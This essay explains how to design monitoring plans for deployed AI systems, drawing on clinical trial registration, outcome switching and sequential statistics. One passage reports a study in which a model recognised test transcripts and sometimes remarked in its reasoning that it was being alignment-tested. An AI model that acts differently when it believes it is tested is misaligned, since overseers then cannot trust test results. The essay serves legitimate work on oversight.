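# Pre-committed and adaptive monitoring plans for deployed AI systems

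## What a monitoring plan fixes and what it leaves open

A monitoring plan for an AI system states in writing what its developer will measure once people are using the system, on which data and how often, and who will take what action in response to which results. Other industries have long monitored their products after sale. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which monitors the effects of drugs across the population. The practice is newer for AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA, only 9% of which had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

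The system being monitored includes the model, which is a function learned from data, as well as the software that supplies its input, the filters on its output, the application people see and the staff who run it all. A developer can therefore change how the system behaves without changing the model, for instance by rewriting the standing instructions that precede every conversation.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

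Developers test their models before release, but these tests can miss rare behaviours, partly because they cover far fewer queries than a model receives in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. One safe answer also doesn't show that a query is safe, because a model can refuse the same request on most tries and give harmful instructions on a few. If every query has the same small probability *p* of producing some behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing the behaviour, while a billion queries would produce about a thousand cases.

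Bigger tests help only so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance works out at a little under 10%.)

They also list three faults of ordinary tests that are unrelated to size. The tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model. They use prompts chosen for being hard or adversarial, so the failure rate in the test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. To measure this, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.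 The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

That result shows that a model can tell tests from real traffic when asked, but not that models usually think about the difference or act on it. The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for unprompted remarks that its alignment was being tested. They found such remarks in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real traffic. The remarks were far more common in tests, but most test samples contained none.

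Even a perfect test's results would become outdated. Williams and colleagues compared how much the rate of each misbehaviour changed during a single model's deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. For the median category, the change within a deployment was larger. They warn that OpenAI was also updating its standing instructions during those months, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. This hardly matters for a monitoring plan, because a rate measured only at release would have gone out of date whatever caused the change. Stein and Dunlop add that performance may change when someone connects a system to a new tool, such as a web browser, or uses it in a new setting, and that nobody can list all such uses beforehand.

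### The parts of a plan

In an invented example, the developer of a chat assistant with millions of users tracks 20 behaviours, including harassment, self-harm content and made-up facts. Every Monday the safety team draws 100,000 replies at random from the past week's conversations. A grader (a second language model with written instructions for each behaviour) marks the replies in which a behaviour occurs. If it marks 74 or more replies as harassment, the head of safety must open an investigation.

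Even this small plan has seven parts: the behaviour, the metric, the data sample, the schedule, the threshold, the action and the person responsible. A developer can fix each part before release, write a rule for changing it, or leave it to staff judgement.

| Part | Fixed | Changed by a written rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The same 20 all year | A behaviour joins the list after 50 user reports | Staff add whatever worries them |
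| Metric | Grader instructions frozen at release | A new grader comes in once it matches human reviewers on 95% of a set of examples | Staff reword the instructions when they see fit |
| Data sample | 100,000 random replies | The sample doubles after a model update | Staff pick conversations that look worth reading |
| Schedule | Every Monday | Daily for two weeks after an update | When somebody suspects trouble |
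| Threshold | 74 harassing replies | A stated formula resets it each quarter | Staff decide whether a rise looks serious |
| Action | Open an investigation | Investigate at the first crossing, return to the old model at the second | Staff choose after seeing the result |
| Person responsible | The head of safety | The chief executive takes over after 48 hours without a decision | Whoever notices |

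A real plan will usually mix the columns. For example, the developer might fix the metric, reset the threshold by formula and leave the action open. The terms "pre-committed" and "adaptive" therefore describe parts of a plan rather than the whole. A part is pre-committed if the developer fixed and recorded it before seeing the data it concerns, so that any later change is visible. The middle column covers planned adaptation, where a value may change under a rule already on record, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed that rule.

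It can take some care to see which parts of a monitoring plan are fixed and which are left open. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and again after a model update, a change to the safety filters or a significant shift in the data. This is a written rule for when the threshold changes, but without a formula, the new value is still a matter of judgement. Deciding which shifts are significant also takes judgement.

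The parts of a plan also depend on one another. A fixed threshold doesn't constrain a developer if the metric is loosely defined, because the developer can stay below 74 by rewording the grader's instructions until fewer replies count as harassment. Changing the sample can have the same effect. Williams and colleagues specify that their sample comes from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and that it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. They say their rates are most representative of this group of conversations. If they had published a rate without listing the exclusions, readers could have mistaken a later change in the exclusions for a change in the model.

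The last two parts, action and person, determine whether a crossed threshold has any consequence. Stein and Dunlop want companies to make a senior member of staff, with a support team, accountable for risk procedures after deployment. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and sorted the techniques they found into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the observing, detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, finding out what went wrong and fixing it. The reviewers count an alert as a response only if something in the system then changes.

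Evidence on which choices work is thin. Of the 78 sources in that review that proposed a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. For generative AI, such as chat assistants, the review found mostly material from outside academic publishing and vendors' claims.

### Prevalence, false alarms and missed detections

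The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of interactions in which it occurs. For the assistant, the estimate is the number of replies the grader marks, divided by 100,000. Williams and colleagues, who also tracked 20 behaviours, measured 63.4 cases of harassment and 3.7 cases of self-harm content per 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.4.

Any such figure depends on the grader's accuracy. If the assistant's grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand, it adds about 100 false cases to every weekly count, more than the number of genuine harassment cases. A steady error like this makes the estimate of prevalence far too high but leaves a large rise visible. An error that changes from week to week is worse because it can also hide a real rise or look like one.

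Even if the grader makes no mistakes and the true prevalence of harassment stays at exactly 60 per 100,000, the weekly counts will vary because each sample contains different conversations. If the replies are independent of one another, the standard deviation is about the square root of 60, or 7.7, so a weekly count of 50 or 70 is unremarkable. In a little under 5% of weeks, the count will reach 74 by chance alone, which is a false alarm (a threshold crossed by chance when nothing has changed).

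The opposite error is a missed detection, where the behaviour becomes more common but the count stays below the threshold. If harassment doubles to 120 per 100,000, the assistant's developer will almost certainly see it in the first week. A doubling in self-harm content is harder to detect. With a normal rate of 4 per 100,000, a threshold of 8 gives about the same 5% risk of a false alarm, but when the true rate doubles to 8, the count stays below the threshold 45% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these rises but raise more false alarms. Reducing both errors at once takes a larger sample. With a million replies a week and a threshold that keeps the same false-alarm risk, the chance of missing the doubling drops below one in a thousand, but the developer pays for ten times as much grading.

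The discussion so far has covered one behaviour at a time, but the assistant has 20. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a statistical note in the *BMJ*, uses the same number in its example. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the average number is one. For the assistant, this means about one false alarm a week, or 52 a year, even if nothing is wrong.

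People are good at explaining such accidents. The same note recounts an exercise in which Lee and colleagues randomly split the records of 1,073 heart patients into two groups and analysed them as if each group had received a different treatment. Overall survival did not differ, but when they divided the patients further, they found a significant difference among those with the most diseased vessels and an abnormally contracting heart. Someone who believed the treatments were real could easily have argued that one of them helps the sickest patients most. A safety team that investigates a chance rise in one of 20 behaviours faces the same temptation to find a cause for it.

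Checks are rarely independent in practice. A reply that counts as harassment may also count as hate speech, so false alarms tend to occur together. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is then below 64%, though the average is still one per week. Statistical corrections for repeated checks reduce false alarms but increase missed detections.

### What practitioners had settled by 2026

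In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the field by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from industry and research attended, as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team eventually read 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The survey is good evidence of what people in the field find difficult, but it does not measure how many developers monitor well, and the literature review stopped in June 2025.

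The six categories of monitoring that came out of this are:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure;
- human factors: whether its outputs are of high quality and people can see what it is doing;
- security: whether it is open to attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and guidelines;
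- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Rao and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, and the assistant's harassment count could fall under more than one. A more important limitation is that the 20 behaviours tracked for the assistant omit outages and effects spread so thinly over thousands of people that no single conversation would reveal them. Better grading would not help detect these problems, because finding them requires looking outside the sample.

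Rao and colleagues list several open questions about what to monitor: whether existing metrics are enough, whether the scope should depend on the level of risk or the particular use, and when an AI feature inside a larger product is too minor to monitor. They also found no agreement on how often to monitor, or on whether the schedule should follow the calendar or respond to events. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" What should trigger a new evaluation and when a developer may stop are also unsettled.

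The other parts of a plan are also unsettled. Participants wanted thresholds for deviation from a baseline and asked whether anyone had established the baselines. One found it unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was found, and another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A developer writing a plan therefore has no agreed standard to copy for any of its seven parts.

Participants also warned of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. A team told to keep harassment below 74 may end up with a model that offends in ways the grader does not catch. They also named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The assistant's list of 20 may reflect which graders were already available as much as which harms matter most.

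If the developer fixes the list of failures to monitor, the metric and the thresholds before release, outsiders can check whether it followed the plan. The more it reserves the right to change, the less they can check. But staff are more likely to find a failure that nobody listed if they are free to change what they measure and where they look.

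## Pre-commitment: what registering clinical trials fixed, and what it did not

Medical researchers have two decades of experience with publicly committing to a plan. Since 2005, leading journals have considered a clinical trial for publication only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before the first patient enrolled. In such a trial, researchers give some people a treatment and others a placebo or different care, usually assigning them at random, and compare the outcomes.

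*Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) lists 20 items that a registry entry must include, among them the treatment, who may take part, the target number of participants, and the primary and key secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the main result the trial was designed to evaluate. Researchers must also state when they will measure each of these outcomes, as in "blood pressure at 12 months". The 20 items do not include an analysis plan, which would name the statistical tests and the rules for excluding patients from the analysis. Researchers may put one in the trial's protocol (the full description of its methods) or register it voluntarily. Psychologists usually use "preregistration" to mean committing to the analysis as well.

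Registering a trial's primary outcome in advance is meant to prevent a company from picking the most favourable result afterwards. Suppose a company tests a useless heart drug and measures five outcomes: heart attacks, strokes, hospital admissions, chest pain and blood pressure. Under the usual 5% significance test, the drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one of them, and the same chance of looking worse. If the company names one primary outcome in advance, its chance of a false success is 2.5%. If it can pick the best of the five afterwards, the chance is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12%, assuming the outcomes are independent. Measuring each outcome at three different times gives 15 chances, which would raise the figure to 32% if all 15 were independent. The true figure would be lower because the same patients' results at different times are correlated. A reader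 who sees only the best result cannot correct for the other 14.

Researchers can choose which measure counts after seeing the results without being dishonest. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes a researcher who predicts only that a treatment will "improve health", finds a benefit on one of five measures and then decides that this measure was the most relevant. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as having been predictable, can make the researcher sincerely believe this.

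### How registration became compulsory

Registries were also meant to reveal unpublished trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* describes data suggesting that the antidepressant paroxetine and several other drugs might be ineffective or harmful. These data became public only when legal proceedings gave access to the companies' internal files.

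A 1997 US law required a registry for trials of experimental drugs for serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened on 29 February 2000, according to the site's *History, Policies, and Laws*. Registration remained largely voluntary until 2004, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals would require it for trials enrolling patients from July 2005. A 2007 US law extended registration to more types of trial, required summary results for some of them and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

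Some companies complied in form only. De Angelis and colleagues complained that certain entries listed the drug as "investigational drug". The editors said they would treat such entries as inadequate. They could enforce this because researchers wanted to publish in their journals.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. One trial in each group found harm, and the rest found no significant difference.

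Two details suggest that the freedom to choose outcomes contributed to the difference. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome, while all the later ones did. And 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57%.

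But this comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference. Ordinary heart care was improving, so new treatments had less benefit to add. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, so Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with effective alternatives instead. They state that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

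Another problem is that "registered" here means registered before publication. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Many of these researchers had probably chosen their outcomes, and perhaps enrolled their patients, before they registered. Registration could still have discouraged them from switching outcomes in the paper, but for these trials it was not the commitment before enrolment that journals later required. Low success rates are also common among very large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that the primary outcome significantly favoured the treatment in 33 of 120.

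Comparing preregistered studies with others from the same period avoids some of these problems, but the results are mixed. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found that drug trials without preregistration show a jump in the number of results at the 5% significance threshold, as expected if researchers adjusted their analyses or withheld results that narrowly missed it. But *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2022), which covers 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in leading economics journals, reports no meaningful difference for preregistered studies in its primary analysis. In psychology, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and found that the preregistered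 ones did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Researchers who choose to preregister may differ from those who don't, so these comparisons don't settle the matter either.

### Comparing papers with the plan

At a minimum, registration leaves a record that somebody can compare with the published paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked for undeclared changes to the outcomes, including outcome switching, which means reporting a different result from the one registered as the main one. They checked each paper against a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was public, against the registry entry. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported.

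The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that were not declared as new. The team sent the journal a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with a discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
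| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Missing secondary outcomes also counted as discrepancies, and the team did not judge whether each discrepancy mattered to patients, so the 58 letters do not show that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion. The *New England Journal* did best on primary outcomes, but 20 of its 22 trials still had something undeclared.

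Editors at *Annals* replied that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. This misses the point, since the reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing allow changes that the paper declares. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, although the papers in the sample included an average of more than five undeclared new outcomes each. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took between one and seven hours per trial.

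The editors had a better argument when they called the registries' entries vague and out of date. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. Researchers could depart from one of these plans and still match another. Precision about timing also mattered. Editors at the *New England Journal* defended one hepatitis C paper by pointing to results from the fourth week of treatment, although the planned outcome was to be measured four weeks after treatment ended.

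Larger reviews than this six-week sample of five journals also find many discrepancies. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pools 89 articles, nearly all on medical research, and estimates that 29–37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50–75% in a secondary one. The reviewers had wanted to count only undisclosed discrepancies, but 57 of the 89 articles did not report whether the discrepancies were disclosed. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* reports that, of 51 trials with a substantive change to an outcome, 90% disclosed it neither in the registry nor in the paper. Only one of the 51 recorded the change while patients were still enrolling.

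Researchers can also edit the registry entry until it matches the paper. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* compares the first registry entry, the last registry entry and the publication for 122 trials. The primary outcome changed in 71% of trials between the first and last entries, but in only 7% between the last entry and publication. Someone who checked the paper against the current entry would have missed most of the changes. To make them detectable, a registry has to keep every old version, as ClinicalTrials.gov does, and the person checking has to read those versions.

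### The dispute over what preregistration adds

The case that preregistration improves the conclusions themselves, as well as exposing deviations, rests on the meaning of a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect. Nosek and colleagues argue that correcting for the number of tests is not enough to keep this probability meaningful, because a researcher who ran only one test may have chosen it after looking at the data. Different data would have led to a different test, and nobody can count the tests that would have been run. Fixing the analysis before seeing the data removes this problem. Nosek and colleagues acknowledge that experimental evidence of the benefit was still lacking.

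Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reply that this emphasis is misplaced. A statistical test supports a theory only as far as the statistical model represents that theory, and in psychology the model often represents the theory badly. A researcher can preregister a random guess and turn out to be right. A strong theory determines which comparisons to make, so its supporters have little room to choose among tests.

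In *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers went through an early draft of the paper he was responding to sentence by sentence. He accepted most of its premises, including that preregistration can't rescue a weak theory, but rejected its conclusion that preregistration is redundant at best. He argued that researchers who use the same data to find a hypothesis and to test it will nearly always see it pass, and he doubted that any theory in psychology is strong enough to dictate a single analysis. He noted that even astrophysicists hide the results from themselves while they decide how to analyse them.

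Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, answered that existing data can test an explanation invented afterwards, provided the explanation has implications beyond the facts it was invented to explain. They also value transparency about what researchers observed, but think it would be better to explain to researchers why this matters and then ask for it. COMPare's findings count against that suggestion, because the guidelines already called for researchers to declare changes, and they declared only 14% of the new outcomes in their papers as new.

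A narrower argument for preregistration avoids much of this. Lakens (2024), in *New paper*, treats it as a way for others to judge how severely a claim was tested, meaning how likely it was to fail the test if it was false. He thinks too little is known to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and he does not recommend it for exploratory research. Mark Rubin objects in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) that even this works only if researchers never deviate from the plan, because once they may adjust the procedure in response to the data, the true rate of false positives is unknown.

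In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and advise researchers who deviate to report, where possible, the results of both the original and revised analyses. Reporting both largely answers Rubin's objection, because the revision does not change the original analysis's known error rate.

In the debate about strong theories, Wagenmakers's position is more convincing for monitoring plans. No theory determines how to word a grader's instructions or which conversations to exclude, and a developer can change the count by changing either. But the warning from Szollosi and colleagues still applies. A developer can register a harassment metric, follow it exactly and publish every result, and the metric may still be a poor measure of what hurts people.

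### Harms that nobody registered

Researchers who fix a primary outcome can still notice other things. Trial staff record adverse events, the medical problems participants have during the trial, whether or not anyone suspects the treatment caused them. At the end, researchers compare how often each kind of event occurred in each group. Since September 2009, trials that must submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov have had to include adverse events, and *Requirements and Implementation Strategies* specifies a table covering each arm of the trial. Researchers therefore commit in advance to collecting and publishing these events without having to predict which ones will occur.

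In Kaplan and Irvin's list of heart trials, SANDS showed a benefit on its primary outcome, the thickness of an artery wall, but patients in the treatment group had significantly more adverse events. Two others, ACCORD-Diabetes and WAVE, showed no significant difference on their primary outcomes but more deaths in the treatment group. Counting deaths from any cause is a useful safeguard because researchers don't have to predict how a treatment might cause death.

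Open collection also has weaknesses. Comparing hundreds of kinds of event will produce some differences by chance, so an unexpected difference is more a reason for another study than a finding. Reporting is also patchy. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of trials after knee replacement, found that 62% of prospectively registered trials reported on adverse events, against 46% of unregistered ones, though the first group had only 13 trials. The journal editors' rule never covered early trials whose main purpose is to look for major unknown toxicity.

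### What carries over to AI monitoring

The editors' rule applies only to trials with a comparison group, and the chat assistant in the earlier example has none. If marked harassment rises from 60 to 90 per 100,000 replies after an update, the cause may be the new model or an election that has angered users. The developer could create a comparison group by leaving a random tenth of users on the old model for a month, and could register that comparison like a trial. This would detect harms that the update introduced but not those that both versions share. The lack of a comparison group is an even bigger problem for open collection. In a trial, the heart attacks in the placebo group show how many would have happened without the drug. Among millions of users, some will harm themselves in any given month, and reports of these cases can't show how many of those users the assistant affected.

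Monitoring also has no end date. A trial's primary outcome has one time point and a target sample size, while the assistant's safety team looks at new counts every Monday indefinitely. Even for a single behaviour, a 5% risk of a false alarm each week becomes a 93% risk of at least one over a year. Researchers who analyse trial data early follow special rules to control this risk. Having no end date also lets a developer choose which period to report. The developer could prevent this by registering its reporting dates, for instance by promising to publish the harassment rate for every calendar quarter, whatever it is.

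A drug remains the same compound throughout a trial, but a developer may change its assistant several times a month. The developer can still commit to a plan for versions that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the risk that researchers will try different language models until they get the result they want. After a pilot on 14 existing models, the team registered its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026, and committed to running the main test on the first eligible model released afterwards. That model was Grok 4.20, and the team repeated the analysis on five later models. A developer could likewise register a metric that applies automatically to each new version. But the experiment kept its datasets constant, whereas an assistant's users change what they ask, partly in response to the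 new version.

Finally, developers usually have no public registry for monitoring plans. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, asks whether the designers publicly registered their plan, with a verifiable date, before building the test. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and proposes that they should. Both concern research and testing rather than monitoring after release. There is no technical obstacle to registering monitoring plans, since general registries already accept plans from any field, and OpenAI's researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4. But developers lack a reason to register. Medical researchers registered trials in large numbers once journals could refuse their papers and the government could fine them. An AI developer doesn't need a journal's approval to release a model, so a regulator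 or a large customer would have to make registration a condition of something the developer wants.

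## Adapting by rules written in advance

A registered monitoring plan can still change, because the developer can also register the rules for changing it. For example, the plan for the chat assistant might double the weekly sample after every model update, which would be a planned adaptation. If the safety team instead doubles the sample because last week's counts looked odd, that is free revision. It may be just as sensible, but an outsider can't tell whether the team would have done the same if the odd counts had been favorable.

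Clinical trial researchers make the same distinction. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" in response to an interim analysis, which is done while the trial is still running. The protocol must describe the possible changes before the trial starts. The definition excludes changes that a committee proposes after unexpected results and changes based only on information from outside the trial.

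Many of these rules determine when researchers may stop a trial early. Researchers need them because every extra look at the results is another chance of a false alarm.

### How repeated looks add up

Suppose a trial compares two equally good treatments, and the researchers test for a difference at the 5% level each time another batch of patients finishes, including all the earlier patients in each test. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance that at least one test will show a significant difference, and the stricter level for each test that would reduce this chance to 5%. The third column below gives the corresponding chance, 1 − 0.95ᵏ, when each of *k* tests uses a new sample.

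| Looks at the 5% level | False alarm, accumulating data | False alarm, new sample each time | Level per look that keeps the accumulating total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% |

The risk grows more slowly with accumulating data because the looks overlap. Four-fifths of the patients at the fifth look were already there at the fourth, so the two results tend to agree. (Not every reference work has the same numbers. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomized trials, gives about 19% for five looks, which is Pocock's figure for ten. A simulation cited in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives 14.3% for five, in line with Pocock.)

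Because the assistant's developer draws a new sample every Monday, 52 checks of one behaviour carry a 93% risk of at least one false alarm. If the developer instead tested the pooled count since January each week, the risk would be about 32%, Pocock's figure for 50 checks. With unlimited checks, however, the risk reaches 100% even for pooled data.

Real counts may vary more than these calculations assume, because one angry user can provoke dozens of harassing replies, so cases arrive in clusters. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list dependence between cases among the main difficulties with records from deployed AI. If clustering doubled the variance of the harassment count, the threshold of 74 would produce a false alarm in about 11% of weeks instead of just under 5%.

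The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk equally among all the checks. Checking 20 behaviours every week for 52 weeks takes 1,040 checks, so keeping the risk of any false alarm in the year below 5% allows each check a risk of about 0.005%. This raises the harassment threshold from 74 to 93. The first weekly check after a doubling would still detect it more than 99% of the time, but if harassment rose by half, to 90 per 100,000, a single check would miss it 61% of the time, compared with 4% before. Detection is worse for self-harm content, whose threshold rises from 8 to 15. A weekly check would catch a doubling, from 4 to 8 per 100,000, less than 2% of the time.

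### Spending an error budget over planned looks

Pocock surveyed the organizers of 40 cancer trials in the 1970s. Thirty-three had analysed their results while the trial was in progress, but of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He recommended a group-sequential design, which allows a fixed number of looks at the data, one after each group of patients.

The design divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the looks. The researchers first choose the total risk, usually 5%, and the number of looks. They then decide how much of the risk to assign to each look and calculate the threshold that uses exactly that much, allowing for the data the look shares with earlier ones. They stop the trial at the first look where the result crosses its threshold. In Pocock's version every look has the same significance level. For five looks this level is 1.58%, which adds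 up to 7.9%, but the total risk is only 5% because the looks share data. Researchers can also assign very little of the risk to the early looks and most of it to the last, so that only an extreme result can stop the trial while it has few patients.

Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for advanced non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, as if the researchers had planned five looks at the data. At the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. A single test would give a p-value of about 0.04, which would ordinarily count as significant. But the plan required a p-value below 0.0158, so the difference was "interesting but inconclusive".

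With the same 5% budget, the developer is more likely to detect a change in the assistant if it checks less often. Suppose it checks the pooled counts at the end of each quarter. That makes 80 checks a year instead of 1,040, so an equal share of the budget allows each check about 0.06%. Over 13 weeks the developer expects 52 cases of self-harm content, and the threshold is 78. If the rate doubled at the start of the quarter, the expected count would be 104, and the check would miss the doubling only about 0.3% of the time. Thirteen strict weekly checks would catch it about 20% of the time. However, with quarterly checks the developer may not find out until the quarter ends.

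Stopping when a count crosses a threshold also tends to exaggerate the rise, because the count is more likely to cross when chance has pushed it up. The FDA draft warns of the same bias in trials that stop early and recommends estimation methods that correct for it. A developer that publishes a rate only when it triggers an alarm will tend to publish one that is too high. When the next sample is closer to normal, the developer will appear to have reduced the problem even if nothing has changed.

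Group-sequential designs are hard to use for monitoring mainly because, as Pocock notes, researchers must decide in advance how many tests to run. An AI system may stay in use for an unknown number of years, and its safety team may want to run an extra test after a troubling news story.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

An e-value measures evidence that something has changed. If nothing has changed, its average is at most 1. It is easiest to understand as the running total from a series of bets. The developer starts with 1 unit and each week stakes the whole total on the rate having risen. If the rate is normal, the developer neither gains nor loses on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by a 1939 theorem called Ville's inequality. The developer can therefore raise an alarm when the total reaches 20 and keep the risk of a false alarm at or below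 5%, however often it checks and however long it monitors.

For a weekly count *x*, one such bet is the probability of *x* if the rate has doubled, divided by its probability if the rate is normal. With self-harm content at a normal rate of 4, and assuming that cases occur independently, this ratio simplifies to

e⁻⁴ × 2ˣ.

A week with 8 cases has a ratio of 0.0183 × 256 = 4.7. If the next week has 5 cases, its ratio is 0.59, and the running product falls to 2.7. A third week with 9 cases has a ratio of 9.4, which raises the product to about 26. That is above 20, so the alarm sounds, even though no single week came near the strict threshold of 15.

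To cover all 20 behaviours, the developer can give each a twentieth of the total false-alarm probability it allows, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 400. If self-harm content doubled on the first day, the product would typically take about four weeks to reach 400, much sooner than the quarterly check would report. For large sets of monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest a less strict approach that limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. One procedure they recommend, called e-BH, ranks the e-values. At a 5% limit, a single behaviour would still need to reach 400 to raise an alarm, but two behaviours would both raise one if each reached 200.

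Abraham Wald proposed a sequential test based on this kind of running ratio in 1945, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. The test never became common in clinical trials, possibly because a trial could go on forever without reaching a decision. This matters less for monitoring, which has no planned end.

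*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) presents a test for scientists who have very few confirmed outcomes. The scientists specify a correction to their model in advance, then use a running product of likelihood ratios to test whether new outcomes support the corrected model better than the uncorrected one. Choi cautions that crossing the threshold does not give a precise estimate of the shift's size. Similarly, the assistant's alarm would mean that a rate of 8 fits the counts better than a rate of 4, but the true rate might be 7 or 12.

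The guarantee also depends on getting the normal rate right. If the normal rate was really 5 all along, the bets favour the developer from the start, and the 5% limit no longer holds. The limit also fails when cases are clustered.

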